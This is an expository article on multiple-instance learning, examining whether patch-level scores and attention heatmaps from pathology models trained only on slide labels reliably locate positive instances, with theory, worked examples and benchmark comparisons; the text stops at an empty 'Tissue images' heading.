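# Whether models trained only on bag labels give trustworthy scores to individual instances

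## What bag labels say about instances, and what a trustworthy score would be

Multiple-instance learning (MIL) is a form of machine learning in which the training labels belong to groups of items, called bags, rather than to the individual items, called instances. The model learns to predict bag labels, but people often also use it to score individual instances, even though its training data has no instance labels.

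Much of the current work is in pathology. A scanned tissue slide can exceed 100,000 pixels on each side (*Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis*), far too large for an ordinary image-recognition network, so software cuts it into patches. Lu, Williamson and colleagues (2021), in *Data-efficient and weakly supervised computational pathology on whole-slide images*, use patches of 256 by 256 pixels, and one slide can yield up to hundreds of thousands of them. Hospital records give a diagnosis for the whole slide, such as "cancer", but not for individual patches. Models can still be trained on these diagnoses alone. Campanella, Hanna and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical-grade computational pathology using weakly supervised deep learning on whole slide images*, used 44,732 slides from 15,187 patients with the reported diagnoses as the only labels, even though the tumour behind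 a prostate cancer diagnosis may cover less than 1% of the tissue.

Once trained, such a model gives every patch a score, and software overlays the scores on the slide as a heatmap, with warm colours for high scores. Readers will naturally take the red areas to be cancer. Lu and colleagues present their heatmaps as showing how much each region of tissue contributes to the model's prediction, and *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis* credits this kind of model with finding the most diagnostically relevant tissue. Doctors can use that information. The US FDA has authorized Paige Prostate, a program that picks out the area of a biopsy image most likely to harbour cancer so that a pathologist can review it. However it was trained, a tool like that is of little use if it picks out the wrong area.

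The way the heatmaps are made is a reason to interpret them cautiously. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) describes rescaling the scores within each slide to run from 0 to 1 before drawing the heatmaps. This preserves the order of the patches within a slide, but it gives every slide, even a healthy one, a patch that scores 1, so the deepest red does not necessarily mean the same thing on two slides. The paper presents its heatmaps as qualitative evidence reviewed by pathologists, not as pixel-level validation, because the model was trained only on slide labels.

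### What a bag label settles

Nearly all of this work rests on one rule, the standard MIL assumption: one positive instance is enough to make a bag positive, and a bag with none is negative. Write $y_i$ for the hidden label of instance $i$, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and the label $Y$ of a bag of $n$ instances is

$$Y = \max(y_1, \dots, y_n).$$

The rule goes back to *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997), which explains it with a locksmith who wants to know what shape a key must have to open a supply room. Every employee has a working key, but each hands over a whole key chain without saying which key it is, and the locksmith can't try the keys in the door. The paper's actual problem was drug design, where a molecule can twist into many shapes, only one or a few of those shapes bind to the target, and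 the laboratory measures the activity of the molecule as a whole. Drug data also include inactive molecules, which are like key chains with no working key.

A negative bag label is more informative about instances than a positive one. Foulds and Frank point out in *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions* that the rule that a bag is positive if it contains at least one positive instance is asymmetric, so swapping "positive" and "negative" changes its meaning. A negative label means that every instance in the bag is negative, but a positive label doesn't show which instances are positive or how many. For example, there are eight ways to label the patches of a three-patch slide. A slide label of "no cancer" leaves one of them possible, and "cancer" leaves seven. With $n$ patches, a positive label rules out only one of the $2^n$ combinations, a negligible fraction for a slide of ten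 thousand patches. The same applies to the sentences of a document, or to the steps of an episode when only the final outcome is known.

So a model has to learn what a positive instance looks like by comparing bags to find something that appears in every positive bag and in no negative one. Tumour fits that description, but other things may too.

The assumption can also fail. Foulds and Frank give the example of sorting photographs into beaches, deserts and oceans. Deserts have sand and oceans have water, so only the combination of the two identifies a beach. In *Multiple Instance Learning*, Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016) add the example of a traffic jam, which requires many cars. In cases like these it isn't clear what a "positive instance" would be, so the question of whether a score finds the positive instances has no good answer.

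Tumour detection is a much better fit, but even there the labels don't always match the slides. When pathologists reviewed the test slides that Campanella and colleagues' models had misclassified, they found 37 mismatches between the recorded diagnosis and what was on the slide. One possible cause is that the laboratory scans only some of the slides in a case, and the tumour may be on one that wasn't scanned.

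Some bag labels give more than a yes or no. In learning from label proportions, the label gives the share of positive instances, such as "75% positive, 25% negative". In *On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets*, Cheplygina, Tax and Loog (2014) expect learning to be easier when the exact share is known than when it is known only that at least one instance is positive.

### Two tasks under one name

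"Multiple-instance learning" covers both learning a bag classifier $F$, which labels a whole bag, and learning an instance classifier $f$, which labels a single instance.

Dietterich and colleagues state that their goal is to approximate $f$, the function that labels individual instances, which makes sense for a chemist who wants to know what shape a drug should have. Yet their main result, 89% correct predictions of whether a molecule smells of musk, is about $F$. They had nothing to check $f$ against because, as Carbonneau and colleagues explain, nobody can observe how strongly one shape of a molecule binds.

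Later work mostly adopted the 1997 paper's measurement but not its goal. Cheplygina, Tax and Loog write that MIL originally aimed to classify bags, with instance labels as a side effect, and Cheplygina, de Bruijne and Pluim (2018) give the same history in *Not-so-supervised*. In the 1997 paper, however, instance labels were the aim and bag classification was the side effect. *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* also defines the goal as classifying new bags correctly. This matters because many papers on $F$ also present instance-level results as heatmaps. Cheplygina, de Bruijne and Pluim observe that any medical imaging study that classifies whole images could also try to locate the disease, but that studies often leave this part unevaluated because they have no local labels.

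Under the standard assumption, a bag is positive if any of its instances is, so the instance labels $f$ determine the bag labels $F$. $F$ also determines $f$, because a bag can contain a single instance, and then $F(\{x\}) = f(x)$. A bag classifier that made no mistakes on bags of any size would therefore also classify instances perfectly. This is a respectable reason for treating the two tasks as one, but real classifiers make mistakes, and nobody tests slide classifiers on single-patch slides. Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, argue that the field still conflates predicting correctly with finding the correct evidence. Cheplygina, Tax and Loog had already recommended caution with instance labels from a classifier built to do well on bags.

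### Where the instance score comes from

How much caution depends partly on how the model gets from patches to slide. With instance pooling, the model scores each instance first and then combines the scores. The simplest version takes the highest:

$$F(B) = \max_i f(x_i).$$

Campanella and colleagues' basic model uses the maximum patch score, calling a slide positive if at least one patch is positive. The instance score is part of the prediction, which is attractive to anyone who wants to interpret that score. But Campanella and colleagues concede that one spurious patch can change the prediction for the whole slide. Lu and colleagues also object that during training the model learns from only one patch per slide, out of possibly hundreds of thousands.

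Embedding pooling reverses the order. A network turns each patch into a feature vector $h_i$ (a list of numbers describing its appearance), the model merges the vectors into one, and a classifier $c$ labels the result:

$$F(B) = c\Big(\sum_i a_i h_i\Big).$$

The weights $a_i$ add up to 1. They can all be equal, which gives a plain average, or the model can learn them, in which case they are attention weights. Lu and colleagues use learned weights, as do many later pathology models. The formula does not include $f$. The classifier $c$ receives only the merged vector and never labels a patch, so the heatmap has to show something else, usually $a_i$. A heatmap of each patch's weight in the merged vector can look identical to a heatmap of estimates that each patch is tumour.

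### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, can be nearly useless for instances. If 100 of a slide's 10,000 patches contain tumour, a model that labels every patch healthy is 99% accurate but misses all 100 tumour patches.

The AUC (area under the curve) avoids this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. The slide with 100 tumour patches and 9,900 healthy ones contains 990,000 pairs of one tumour patch and one healthy patch, and the AUC is the fraction of those pairs in which the tumour patch scores higher, again counting ties as half. A perfect ranking gets 1. The model that gives every patch the same score gets 0.5, the same as chance, and a model that ranks every healthy patch above every tumour patch gets 0. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't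 show what threshold should separate "tumour" from "healthy".

One can compute an AUC over bags or over instances, and the two are easy to confuse. Campanella and colleagues' max-pooling models reached AUCs of 0.986 for prostate cancer, 0.986 for a common skin cancer and 0.965 for breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. These results are excellent, but they all measure performance on slides, which are the bags, rather than on instances.

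### Four things "trustworthy" can mean

Most obviously, an instance score should rank positive instances above negative ones. A pathologist needs this ranking from a heatmap, and instance-level AUC measures it directly. But computing that AUC requires instance labels, and MIL is used because those labels are missing. Someone has to outline the tumours by hand on at least a test set, or build artificial bags from instances whose labels are known.

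A score can also be trustworthy in the sense that it reflects what the model used. Testing this requires no instance labels, because the score is checked against the model's behavior rather than the tissue. Li and Su test it by intervention. A set $S$ of patches is sufficient if the prediction barely changes when the model gets only those patches, $|F(S) - F(B)| \le \delta_s$, and necessary if the prediction changes a lot when the model gets everything except them, $|F(B \setminus S) - F(B)| \ge \delta_n$, where the tester picks the thresholds $\delta_s$ and $\delta_n$. Across nine kinds of model and nine datasets, keeping only the patches with the highest attention lowered macro-F1, a measure of classification quality that runs from 0 to 1, by 0.078. Removing those patches changed it by only 0.033. *ReaMIL* (2026) raises the same concern that attention may not track causal importance and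 that highly attended patches can be redundant or partly spurious.

The highlighted patches could still be tumour despite the 0.033. Li and Su found that about 73% of the slides in a breast-tumour set contained at least two separate groups of patches, each enough to preserve the model's decision. If a slide is full of tumour, removing some of it doesn't change the model's decision. The opposite mismatch is worse. If a model has learned to recognise the ink surgeons use to mark suspicious tissue, a heatmap that highlights the ink accurately shows what the model used but not where the cancer is.

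A trustworthy score should also survive retraining on slightly different data. If two models trained on nearly the same slides get equally good results but highlight different tissue, at least one of the heatmaps is misleading as a map of all the tumour. Cheplygina, de Bruijne and Pluim report an experiment that retrained classifiers on random resamples of one training set and found that the best bag classifier could give unstable predictions for instances. *ASMIL* (Ye, Hamidi and colleagues, 2026) tracked four attention-based methods during training on two public collections of slides and found that the attention kept oscillating from one pass through the data to the next. This happened within a single training run, so it is only indirect evidence about retraining, but it suggests that a heatmap may depend on when training stopped. Stability is easy to check because it requires no instance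 labels, but it doesn't show that a score is correct, since a model that highlights ink every time would also pass.

Finally, a score may become unreliable when the composition of bags changes. Bags can differ in size, in their share of positives, and in which negatives appear alongside the positives. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of bears, which are mostly photographed in the wild. Forest is therefore good evidence that a photograph contains a bear, and a model that uses this evidence will classify photographs better, but it is also more likely to score the forest itself as bear. This becomes a problem when the model is given a photograph of a forest without a bear. Carbonneau and colleagues consider medical images easier than photographs in one respect, because healthy tissue has a limited range of appearances and a training set can cover most of it, whereas people can appear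 against almost any background.

Such changes do occur in pathology. Lu and colleagues, for example, applied models trained on large surgical specimens to small biopsies. Attention weights have an arithmetical problem in addition to the statistical one, because the weights in a bag must add up to 1. Duplicating every patch in a bag halves each patch's weight, even though the tissue is unchanged.

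## Why correct bag predictions leave instance scores undetermined

Suppose a classifier labels single instances, and labels a bag positive whenever it flags at least one instance in it. Its true positive rate, $TP$, is the share of positive instances that it flags, and its true negative rate, $TN$, is the share of negative instances that it leaves unflagged. These rates describe how good the classifier is on instances, but they don't determine its accuracy on bags, which also depends on how the instances are grouped.

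### From instance errors to bag errors

Take a negative bag with $n$ instances. The classifier gets this bag right only if it leaves all $n$ instances unflagged. If its errors on the instances of a bag are independent of one another, the probability of that is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{negative bag}) = TN^n.$$

Now take a positive bag with $n$ negative and $p$ positive instances. The classifier gets this bag wrong only if it flags nothing at all, which means leaving every negative unflagged and also missing every positive. So

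$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{positive bag}) = 1 - TN^n(1-TP)^p.$$

A false alarm therefore spoils a negative bag, but it can make the prediction for a positive bag correct.

For example, the table compares two classifiers on data in which one instance in seven is positive and half the bags are positive. It gives their accuracy on instances, and their accuracy on bags for two ways of grouping the same instances. C1 flags most instances ($TN = 0.2$, $TP = 0.9$), while C2 flags far fewer ($TN = 0.7$, $TP = 0.2$).

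| | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instance accuracy | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Bag accuracy: negative bags hold 5 negatives, positive bags hold 1 negative and 1 positive | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Bag accuracy: negative bags hold 1 negative, positive bags hold 5 negatives and 1 positive | 0.60 | 0.78 |

C1's instance accuracy is $\frac{6}{7}(0.2) + \frac{1}{7}(0.9) = 0.30$. When the negative bags hold five instances each, C1 gets almost none of them right, since $0.2^5 = 0.0003$, but it gets $1 - 0.2 \times 0.1 = 98\%$ of the positive bags right, for an average of 0.49. C2 gets 17% of the negative bags and 44% of the positive bags right, for an average of 0.30. So C1 is much worse than C2 on instances but better on bags. With the other grouping, C2 is better on both, although neither classifier has changed.

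Even C2's win is less impressive than it looks. With six instances in each positive bag, it gets 87% of the positive bags right but finds the one positive instance in only 20% of them. In another 67%, it misses the positive instance but still gets the bag right because it wrongly flags at least one of the five negatives.

Good classifiers have this problem too, not just poor ones like C1 and C2, because in large bags missed positives can have little effect on bag accuracy while false alarms reduce it sharply. A classifier that finds only 30% of positive instances will still flag at least one in 97% of bags that contain ten of them. But a classifier that is right on 99% of negative instances will get only 37% of negative bags right if they hold 100 instances each. To get 95% of healthy slides right at 10,000 patches per slide, a classifier can raise only about one false alarm per 195,000 healthy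 patches. Someone who picks models by their slide accuracy will therefore tend to pick models that flag very few patches, even within tumours.

A model's error rate on instances limits its error rate on bags, but no such inequality holds in the other direction. Doran and Ray (2016) prove in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions* that the bag error rate is at most the instance error rate multiplied by the size of the largest bag. For slides of 10,000 patches, this bound guarantees a bag error below 5% only if the instance error is below 0.0005%.

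The formulas above also rely heavily on independence. Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, consider it implausible that the instances of a bag are even approximately independent, since a bag usually describes one complex object. Neighbouring patches of a slide share a patient, a stain and a scanner, so a classifier that errs on one of them is more likely to err on the next. The way errors are spread across bags can greatly change bag accuracy while instance accuracy stays the same. Suppose again that a classifier wrongly flags 1% of negative instances, in bags of 100. If every negative bag contains exactly one false alarm, the classifier gets none of those bags right, an example Carbonneau and colleagues use to illustrate the gap between classifying bags and classifying instances. If the false alarms instead fill 1% of the negative bags, it gets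 the other 99% right. Carbonneau and colleagues also report that in earlier experiments performance on bags and on instances correlated only weakly.

### Errors that bag labels cannot reveal

A classifier can also label every bag correctly and still be wrong about the instances. Doran and Ray (2013), in *A theoretical and empirical analysis of support vector machine methods*, spell out what fitting the bag labels requires. The classifier must put at least one instance from each positive bag on the positive side of its boundary, and every instance from each negative bag on the negative side. They show that one well-known algorithm, MI-SVM, amounts to minimising the following penalty, along with a term that keeps the model simple:

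$$\ell = \sum_i \begin{cases} \min_j \xi_{ij} & \text{if bag } i \text{ is positive} \\ \max_j \xi_{ij} & \text{if bag } i \text{ is negative} \end{cases}$$

Here $\xi_{ij}$ measures how far instance $j$ of bag $i$ falls short of the side that matches the bag's label. The penalty for a negative bag depends on its worst instance, so every instance has to be on the correct side. For a positive bag, it depends only on the best instance, and the others can have any scores without changing it.

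A model can classify every bag correctly and still miss most positive instances. Suppose every positive slide contains ten tumour patches, and a model flags one of them on each slide and nothing on healthy slides. Its bag accuracy is 100%, but its recall, the share of positive instances that it finds, is 10%. *Rethinking Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) explains that a bag classifier can be right as soon as it distinguishes one easy positive instance, after which the training objective does little to improve its detection of harder ones. Bag accuracy does not reveal this failure as long as every positive slide has an easy patch, but the model may miss a slide that has only hard ones, which could happen with a small or early tumour.

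Once a model has flagged one instance in a bag, flagging more doesn't change the bag prediction, so false alarms in a positive bag don't make its prediction wrong. Suppose each positive slide has 10 tumour patches and 90 healthy ones, and a model flags one tumour patch and 20 healthy patches on each. If it flags nothing on the negative slides, every slide prediction is correct, but only one in 21 of the flagged patches is tumour.

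If a model scores each patch by its appearance alone and wrongly flags a patch on a positive slide, it will also flag similar patches on healthy slides and misclassify those slides. So false alarms can go undetected only on negative instances that look different from anything in the negative bags. Carbonneau and colleagues illustrate the problem with two decision boundaries that both classify every bag correctly, though only one classifies every instance correctly. Adding negative bags helps because it gives the model more examples of what not to flag.

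More data doesn't always reveal which instances make a bag positive. In *Learning Instance Concepts from Multiple-Instance Data with Bags as Distributions*, Doran and Ray (2014) imagine someone learning to recognise spoons from photographs labelled only by whether they contain a spoon. Every photograph has either both a spoon and a fork or neither, so a spoon detector, a fork detector and a detector of either one give the same answer on every photograph. More photographs of the same sort would not distinguish the three, but a single photograph of a fork without a spoon, labelled negative, would rule out the last two.

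The three detectors differ in how well they score instances. Suppose each positive photograph has one spoon, one fork and eight regions of background, each negative photograph has ten regions of background, and there are equal numbers of each. Each detector gives a score of 1 to what it detects and 0 to everything else. Only spoons count as positive regions, so forks make up one in 19 of the negative regions. The spoon detector has an instance AUC of 1. The detector that responds to either scores spoons the same as forks and higher than background, which gives it an AUC of 0.97. The fork detector scores spoons lower than forks and the same as background, which gives it 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. All three have perfect bag accuracy, so testing on more bags of this kind can't show which one training has produced.

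In the most extreme case, every bag contains both a positive and a negative instance. All the bags are then positive, and as Sabato and Tishby note, nobody can use the labels to tell positive instances from negative ones. They say this is why learning to classify bags does not in general yield a good classifier for instances.

### When the label gives a proportion

A label that gives the share of positive instances rules out some of these errors. If a slide is labelled as having 10% tumour patches, a model that flags only 1% of its patches has failed.

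But shares are uninformative when they are the same for every bag. If every bag is 30% positive, a model can give every instance a score of 0.3. Its average score then matches every bag label exactly, but its AUC is 0.5. *On Learning from Label Proportions* (Yu, Choromanski and colleagues, 2014) describes a worse case, in which every bag is half positive. A classifier can then get every instance wrong and still match every bag's proportion.

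Proportions are more informative when bags are nearly pure. Yu and colleagues prove that if at least a fraction $1-\eta$ of a bag's instances have the same label, a classifier that predicts the bag's proportion exactly must be right on at least $1 - 2\eta$ of its instances. If a bag is 90% positive, for example, the classifier can wrongly flag at most the 10% that are negative. To keep the proportion right, it must miss one positive for each negative it flags, so it can be wrong on at most 20% of the bag. At $\eta = 0.5$ the bound is zero, which is the swapped-label case. Yu and colleagues also show that the bound can't be improved without further assumptions.

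It also helps if bags differ from each other. Yu and colleagues used 1994 census data on 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000, with only the share of high earners in each group as labels. Grouping people by family relationship gave five bags and an error of 18.6%, compared with 24.2% for a baseline that gives everyone their group's majority label. Grouping by race also gave five bags, but the error was 24.0%, barely below the baseline's 24.3%. They attributed the small improvement to the racial groups having very similar distributions of people, so that most of the bags added no new information.

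The usual way to train on proportions is to compare a bag's average score with its label. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching*, show that this leaves information unused. In a bag of two instances, one of them positive, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 have the right average but imply a 25% chance that both instances are positive, which the label rules out. Their method penalises such mismatches for pairs, triples and larger groups of instances. They prove that using larger groups never enlarges the set of best-fitting classifiers, and never removes the ideal classifier from that set if the model is flexible enough to represent it. On images of 13 types of blood cell, grouped mostly by patient, macro-F1 rose from 29% when matching averages to 52% when matching groups of up to three cells and 70% with groups of up to eight.

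Still, in the two-instance bag, scores of 1 and 0 fit perfectly whichever instance gets the 1. If every bag consists of one cat and one dog, and "cat" is the positive class, a model that labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat still fits every bag label. Ma and colleagues therefore don't prove that their method converges on the correct instance classifier. Their method was also less accurate with larger bags. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, it classified 94% of single images correctly after training on random bags of 16, and 67% after training on random bags of 128.

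### When bag labels do settle the instances

Instance labels can still be recovered if a bag classifier $F$ is correct on all possible bags, including those with a single instance, because $F$ then determines the instance classifier $f$.

Suppose a model is trained to predict whether a photograph contains a spoon, and every photograph contains either both a spoon and a fork or neither. A model that detects only forks will label every photograph correctly, but it will label a crop of just the fork "spoon" and a crop of just the spoon "no spoon". Test sets made of whole photographs contain no such crops, so perfect accuracy on them doesn't rule out failure on individual instances.

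Single-instance bags aren't strictly necessary, however. If $N$ is a set of instances known to be negative, then under the standard assumption

$$F(N \cup \{x\}) = f(x),$$

so a photograph of a fork on an empty table answers the question as well as a photograph of the fork alone. What matters is whether each kind of negative instance sometimes turns up in a bag without any positives.

Doran and Ray turned this idea into a condition in their 2014 paper. They treat each bag as a probability distribution over instances, the way a molecule spends more time in some shapes than in others. Data come from choosing a bag at random and then drawing an instance from it. For each instance $x$, define

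$$c(x) = P(\text{the bag is positive} \mid \text{the instance drawn is } x).$$

This is the share of the appearances of $x$ that occur in positive bags. Doran and Ray then require two things:

- If $x$ is positive, $c(x) = 1$, because positive instances never occur in negative bags.
- If $x$ is negative, $c(x) \le 1 - \gamma$, for some fixed $\gamma > 0$ that applies to every negative instance.

Forks violate the second requirement because they appear only in positive bags and so have $c(x) = 1$, just like spoons. The forest around a bear is a milder problem because some photographs show forests without bears. This puts $c(x)$ below 1 for forest, and enough data will reveal the difference.

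Under these conditions, Doran and Ray prove that bag labels are enough to learn an accurate instance classifier. Their proof copies each bag's label onto its instances, which wrongly labels some negative instances positive but never labels a positive instance negative. Because the errors go only one way, it works to consider only classifiers that flag no instances from negative bags as positive, and to choose from these the one that flags the most instances from positive bags. The number of examples that suffices grows in proportion to $1/(\varepsilon\gamma)$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error. Even with enough data, carrying out this strategy can be computationally intractable for some types of classifier.

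The size of $\gamma$ depends on how the bags are formed. If each bag is a random draw of $r$ instances from a common pool, a negative instance lands in a negative bag only when the other $r-1$ instances are also negative. Doran and Ray therefore derive $\gamma = p_{\text{neg}}^{\,r-1}$, where $p_{\text{neg}}$ is the share of negatives in the pool. With 99% negatives, $\gamma$ is 0.37 for bags of 100 and about 0.00004 for bags of 1,000. For slide-sized bags, it would be practically zero.

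Because some patients have no cancer and all of their tissue is negative, slides aren't random draws from a common pool. If half the slides are healthy, and healthy tissue looks the same on all slides, $\gamma$ is about 0.5 no matter how many patches a slide has. But $\gamma$ has to hold for every kind of negative patch, so the worst kind determines its value. If some type of inflamed tissue occurs beside tumours and only 2% of its appearances are on healthy slides, $\gamma$ is at most 0.02, even if all other healthy tissue is easy to classify.

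The conditions allow some wrong labels. If a slide with a cancer diagnosis shows no tumour, it only adds negative instances with a positive label, which lowers $\gamma$ but does not violate the conditions. A tumour on a slide labelled healthy does violate them, because it puts a positive instance in a negative bag.

The more serious difficulty is that bag labels can't confirm that $\gamma$ is above zero. A negative instance that appears only in positive bags has the same $c(x)$ as a positive one. Ruling out such companions requires knowledge about forks, or about tissue, that the bag labels don't contain.

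### Why a good ranking can come with poor accuracy

The strategy above treats positive and negative labels differently. Doran and Ray show that if the aim is only to rank instances, ordinary supervised learning is enough. Their term for this is single-instance learning, which means copying each bag's label onto its instances and training a standard model as if those labels were correct.

Given enough data, a model trained on copied bag labels estimates $c(x)$, which ranks every positive instance above every negative one, even though most of the copied labels on a typical positive slide are wrong. Positives have $c(x) = 1$ and negatives have at most $1-\gamma$. If the model's estimate is always within $\gamma/2$ of $c(x)$, every positive scores above $1 - \gamma/2$ and every negative scores below it, so the AUC is 1.

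Suppose that $\gamma = 0.1$ and that $c(x)$ is 0.9 for all negatives. Positives then score about 1 and negatives about 0.9. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the model classifies every patch as positive, so its accuracy on a slide with 1% tumour is 1%. A threshold of 0.95 would classify every patch correctly, but choosing it requires knowing $\gamma$, and Doran and Ray leave open whether anyone can pick the threshold accurately without knowing it. A heatmap from such a model could order the patches very well and still give no usable estimate of how much of the slide is tumour.

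Doran and Ray confirmed the effect on artificial data. They drew points from two overlapping clusters, gave each negative point a positive label with probability $1-\gamma$, and trained a standard classifier on the result. With enough training points, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.95 even for small values of $\gamma$. But at $\gamma = 0.1$, its accuracy stayed below 50.2% no matter how many points they added.

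However, the theorem's bound on the number of examples grows roughly with $1/(\varepsilon\gamma p)^4$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the acceptable shortfall in AUC and $p$ is the share of whichever class is rarer. Halving $\gamma$ multiplies this by 16. For a shortfall of 0.05, a $\gamma$ of 0.5 and 1% positive instances, it comes to about $2.6 \times 10^{14}$ examples before any constants. This is an upper bound for the worst case, and real problems may need far fewer, so a hospital can't use the theorem to determine whether its archive is large enough.

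Results on real data are encouraging on average. Doran and Ray tested single-instance learning on 12 image datasets in which the same backgrounds appear behind different objects, so background regions occur in both positive and negative bags and $\gamma$ should be above zero. Single-instance learning had poor instance accuracy compared with four methods designed for bags, but it matched the best of them on instance AUC. Their 2016 paper extended the AUC comparison to 45 datasets of images, newsgroup posts and birdsong, all with instance labels for testing, and single-instance learning had the best average rank.

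A good average rank only shows that a method did well relative to others, though, and the AUCs varied widely. Single-instance learning scored above 0.9 on 17 of the 45 datasets and below 0.7 on nine. On one of the newsgroup datasets it scored 0.454, worse than chance, while a method designed for bags reached 0.940 with the same bag labels. The labels in that dataset therefore contained enough information to rank the instances, but single-instance learning failed to extract it.

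## How far bag and instance performance diverge in experiments

Several groups have compared bag and instance performance on the few datasets that have instance labels. Carbonneau and colleagues conclude from such comparisons that the best bag classifier is rarely the best instance classifier. But how much the two kinds of performance diverge depends heavily on the data, and on some datasets they correlate almost perfectly.

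### Fourteen learners, ranked twice

One of these comparisons, published in 2014, covered 14 learning algorithms and three kinds of data: photographs from the SIVAL collection, posts from internet newsgroups, and tables of records from UCI, a public repository of machine-learning data.

| Data | Datasets | Bags per dataset | Instances per bag | Positive share in positive bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
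| SIVAL photographs | 25 | 120 | 31 or 32 | 3% to 91%, average 26% |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 100 | 8 to 84, average 40 | 2% to 7%, average 3.6% |
| UCI records | 27 | 178 to 1,858 | 2 to 10 | 10% to 67% |

Each SIVAL photograph shows one of 25 objects. Its segments are the instances, and those that show the target object are positive. The experimenters built the UCI bags themselves and named the datasets after their make-up. "Diabetes 1/2", for example, groups patient records into bags of two, with one positive record in each positive bag.

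The experiments tested every algorithm by 10-fold cross-validation, training it on nine tenths of the bags, testing it on the remaining tenth, and rotating until every bag had been used for testing. This gave each algorithm a bag AUC and an instance AUC on each dataset.

To see how well the two agreed, they ranked the 14 learners by bag AUC, ranked them again by instance AUC, and computed the correlation between the rankings. If $d_j$ is the difference between learner $j$'s two ranks, and there are $n$ learners and no ties, the rank correlation is

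$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The rank correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. To reflect the practical choice between two learners, the experimenters also estimated the probability that the one with the higher bag AUC also has the higher instance AUC. Fourteen learners make 91 pairs, so the estimate is the fraction of those pairs in which this holds. A result of 0.5 would mean that choosing by bag AUC is no better than a coin toss.

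On Diabetes 1/2, the rank correlation between bag and instance performance was 0.96. A version of logistic regression adapted to bags ranked first on both. When two classifiers were compared, the one that did better on bags had a 0.86 to 0.97 chance of also doing better on instances, so bag results were a good basis for choosing a model there.

On three of the photograph datasets, the correlations between bag and instance performance were −0.41, −0.56 and −0.43. In the dataset with −0.56, the target is a can of WD-40. Citation-kNN, which classifies a bag by comparing it with similar bags, ranked first of the 14 learners on instances, with an AUC of 0.825, and last on bags, with 0.255. MIEMDD, which looks for a single point in feature space that best represents the positive instances, ranked second on bags, with 0.890, but last on instances, with 0.464, slightly worse than guessing. The squared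 rank differences of all 14 learners add up to 710, so $\rho = 1 - 4260/2730 = -0.56$. The correlation is still −0.45 without Citation-kNN, whose bag AUC is far below chance.

Choosing the learner with the best bag AUC lowered instance AUC more on some datasets than on others. With a WD-40 can as the target, that learner had an instance AUC of 0.753, compared with the best available 0.825. With a box of green tea, the figures were 0.698 and 0.829. With an Ajax product, the learner with the best bag AUC scored 0.966 on bags but only 0.568 on instances, while another learner had an instance AUC of 0.833.

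These three datasets are not isolated cases. The experimenters give the pairwise chance, with a 95% interval, for 24 of the photograph datasets. In six of them the whole interval lies below 0.5, so the better bag classifier was usually the worse instance classifier. In three it lies above 0.5, and in the other fifteen it includes 0.5. For every newsgroup and UCI dataset, the whole interval lies above 0.5, though often well short of 1. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the 91 pairs all reuse the same 14 learners. Wider intervals would make it even harder to claim that bag AUC was a useful guide on the photographs.

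### What separates the datasets

Bag size is one likely reason that bag and instance performance diverge. The experimenters built several datasets from the same records, so some comparisons change only the bags. With spam e-mails in bags of two, where each positive bag held one positive e-mail, the chance that the better bag classifier was also the better instance classifier was 0.75 to 0.90. In bags of ten with one positive, it was 0.57 to 0.76. For census records, it fell from 0.81–0.94 to 0.63–0.81. There were fewer spam bags when the bags were larger, which might have contributed to the drop, but there were 1,200 census bags in both cases. Classifying bags and classifying instances are the same task when each bag holds one instance, so one would expect agreement to weaken as bags grow.

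Bag size can't be the whole explanation, because newsgroup bags are larger on average than photograph bags and still showed better agreement. The number of positives per bag may explain the difference. A positive newsgroup bag with 40 posts contains only one or two positive posts, so a learner that finds the most obvious one has found at least half of them. In a photograph, the object typically fills about eight of the 31 or 32 segments, and a learner can classify the photograph from one of them and ignore the rest.

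Seven of the 14 learners follow the standard MIL assumption. On the photographs, their instance AUC was often below their bag AUC, even though they might seem the safest source of instance scores. When the experimenters looked at individual predictions, they found that these learners were almost always right about negative segments and good at finding the most positive segment in a photograph, but often missed other positive segments.

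Background shortcuts are unlikely to explain why the bag and instance rankings differed. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that all 25 objects appear in the same surroundings, so the background carries no information about which object is present.

Carbonneau and colleagues ran an experiment that isolates the effect of missed positives. They made bags of 20 records from a letter-recognition dataset, in which each record describes one letter, and counted three letters as positive. Raising the share of positives did not always improve instance classification for learners that optimize bag accuracy, since recognizing one of the three letters was enough to get a bag right.

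One study compared instance classifiers on 58 problems with photographs, birdsong and newsgroup posts. The two best both started by copying each bag's label onto its instances. One of them, mi-SVM, then repeatedly relabelled the instances with its own predictions and retrained. Learners that optimize bag accuracy did worse. But in a 2014 comparison, logistic regression adapted to bags often had a higher instance AUC on the newsgroup and UCI data than ordinary logistic regression with copied labels.

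The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion too. On the Ajax, WD-40 and green tea photographs, the rank correlation between bag and instance accuracy was 0.84, 0.80 and 0.79 respectively, while the correlations for AUC were negative. On a newsgroup about atheism, the correlation was lower for accuracy (0.41) than for AUC (0.82). One learner in that dataset labelled 98.3% of posts correctly but had an instance AUC of 0.384. Only about 2% of all posts are positive, so labelling every post negative would have been about as accurate.

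When bags are small and the positives look alike, a modern model can do well at both levels. *milearn* (2025), which introduces an MIL software package, reports a test on 10,000 bags of five handwritten digits, where a bag is positive if it contains a chosen digit, such as a 3. The model classified 96% of bags correctly and identified the key digit with 99% accuracy. This task is about as easy as MIL gets, since there is one kind of positive instance and only four other digits in the bag.

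### Tissue images

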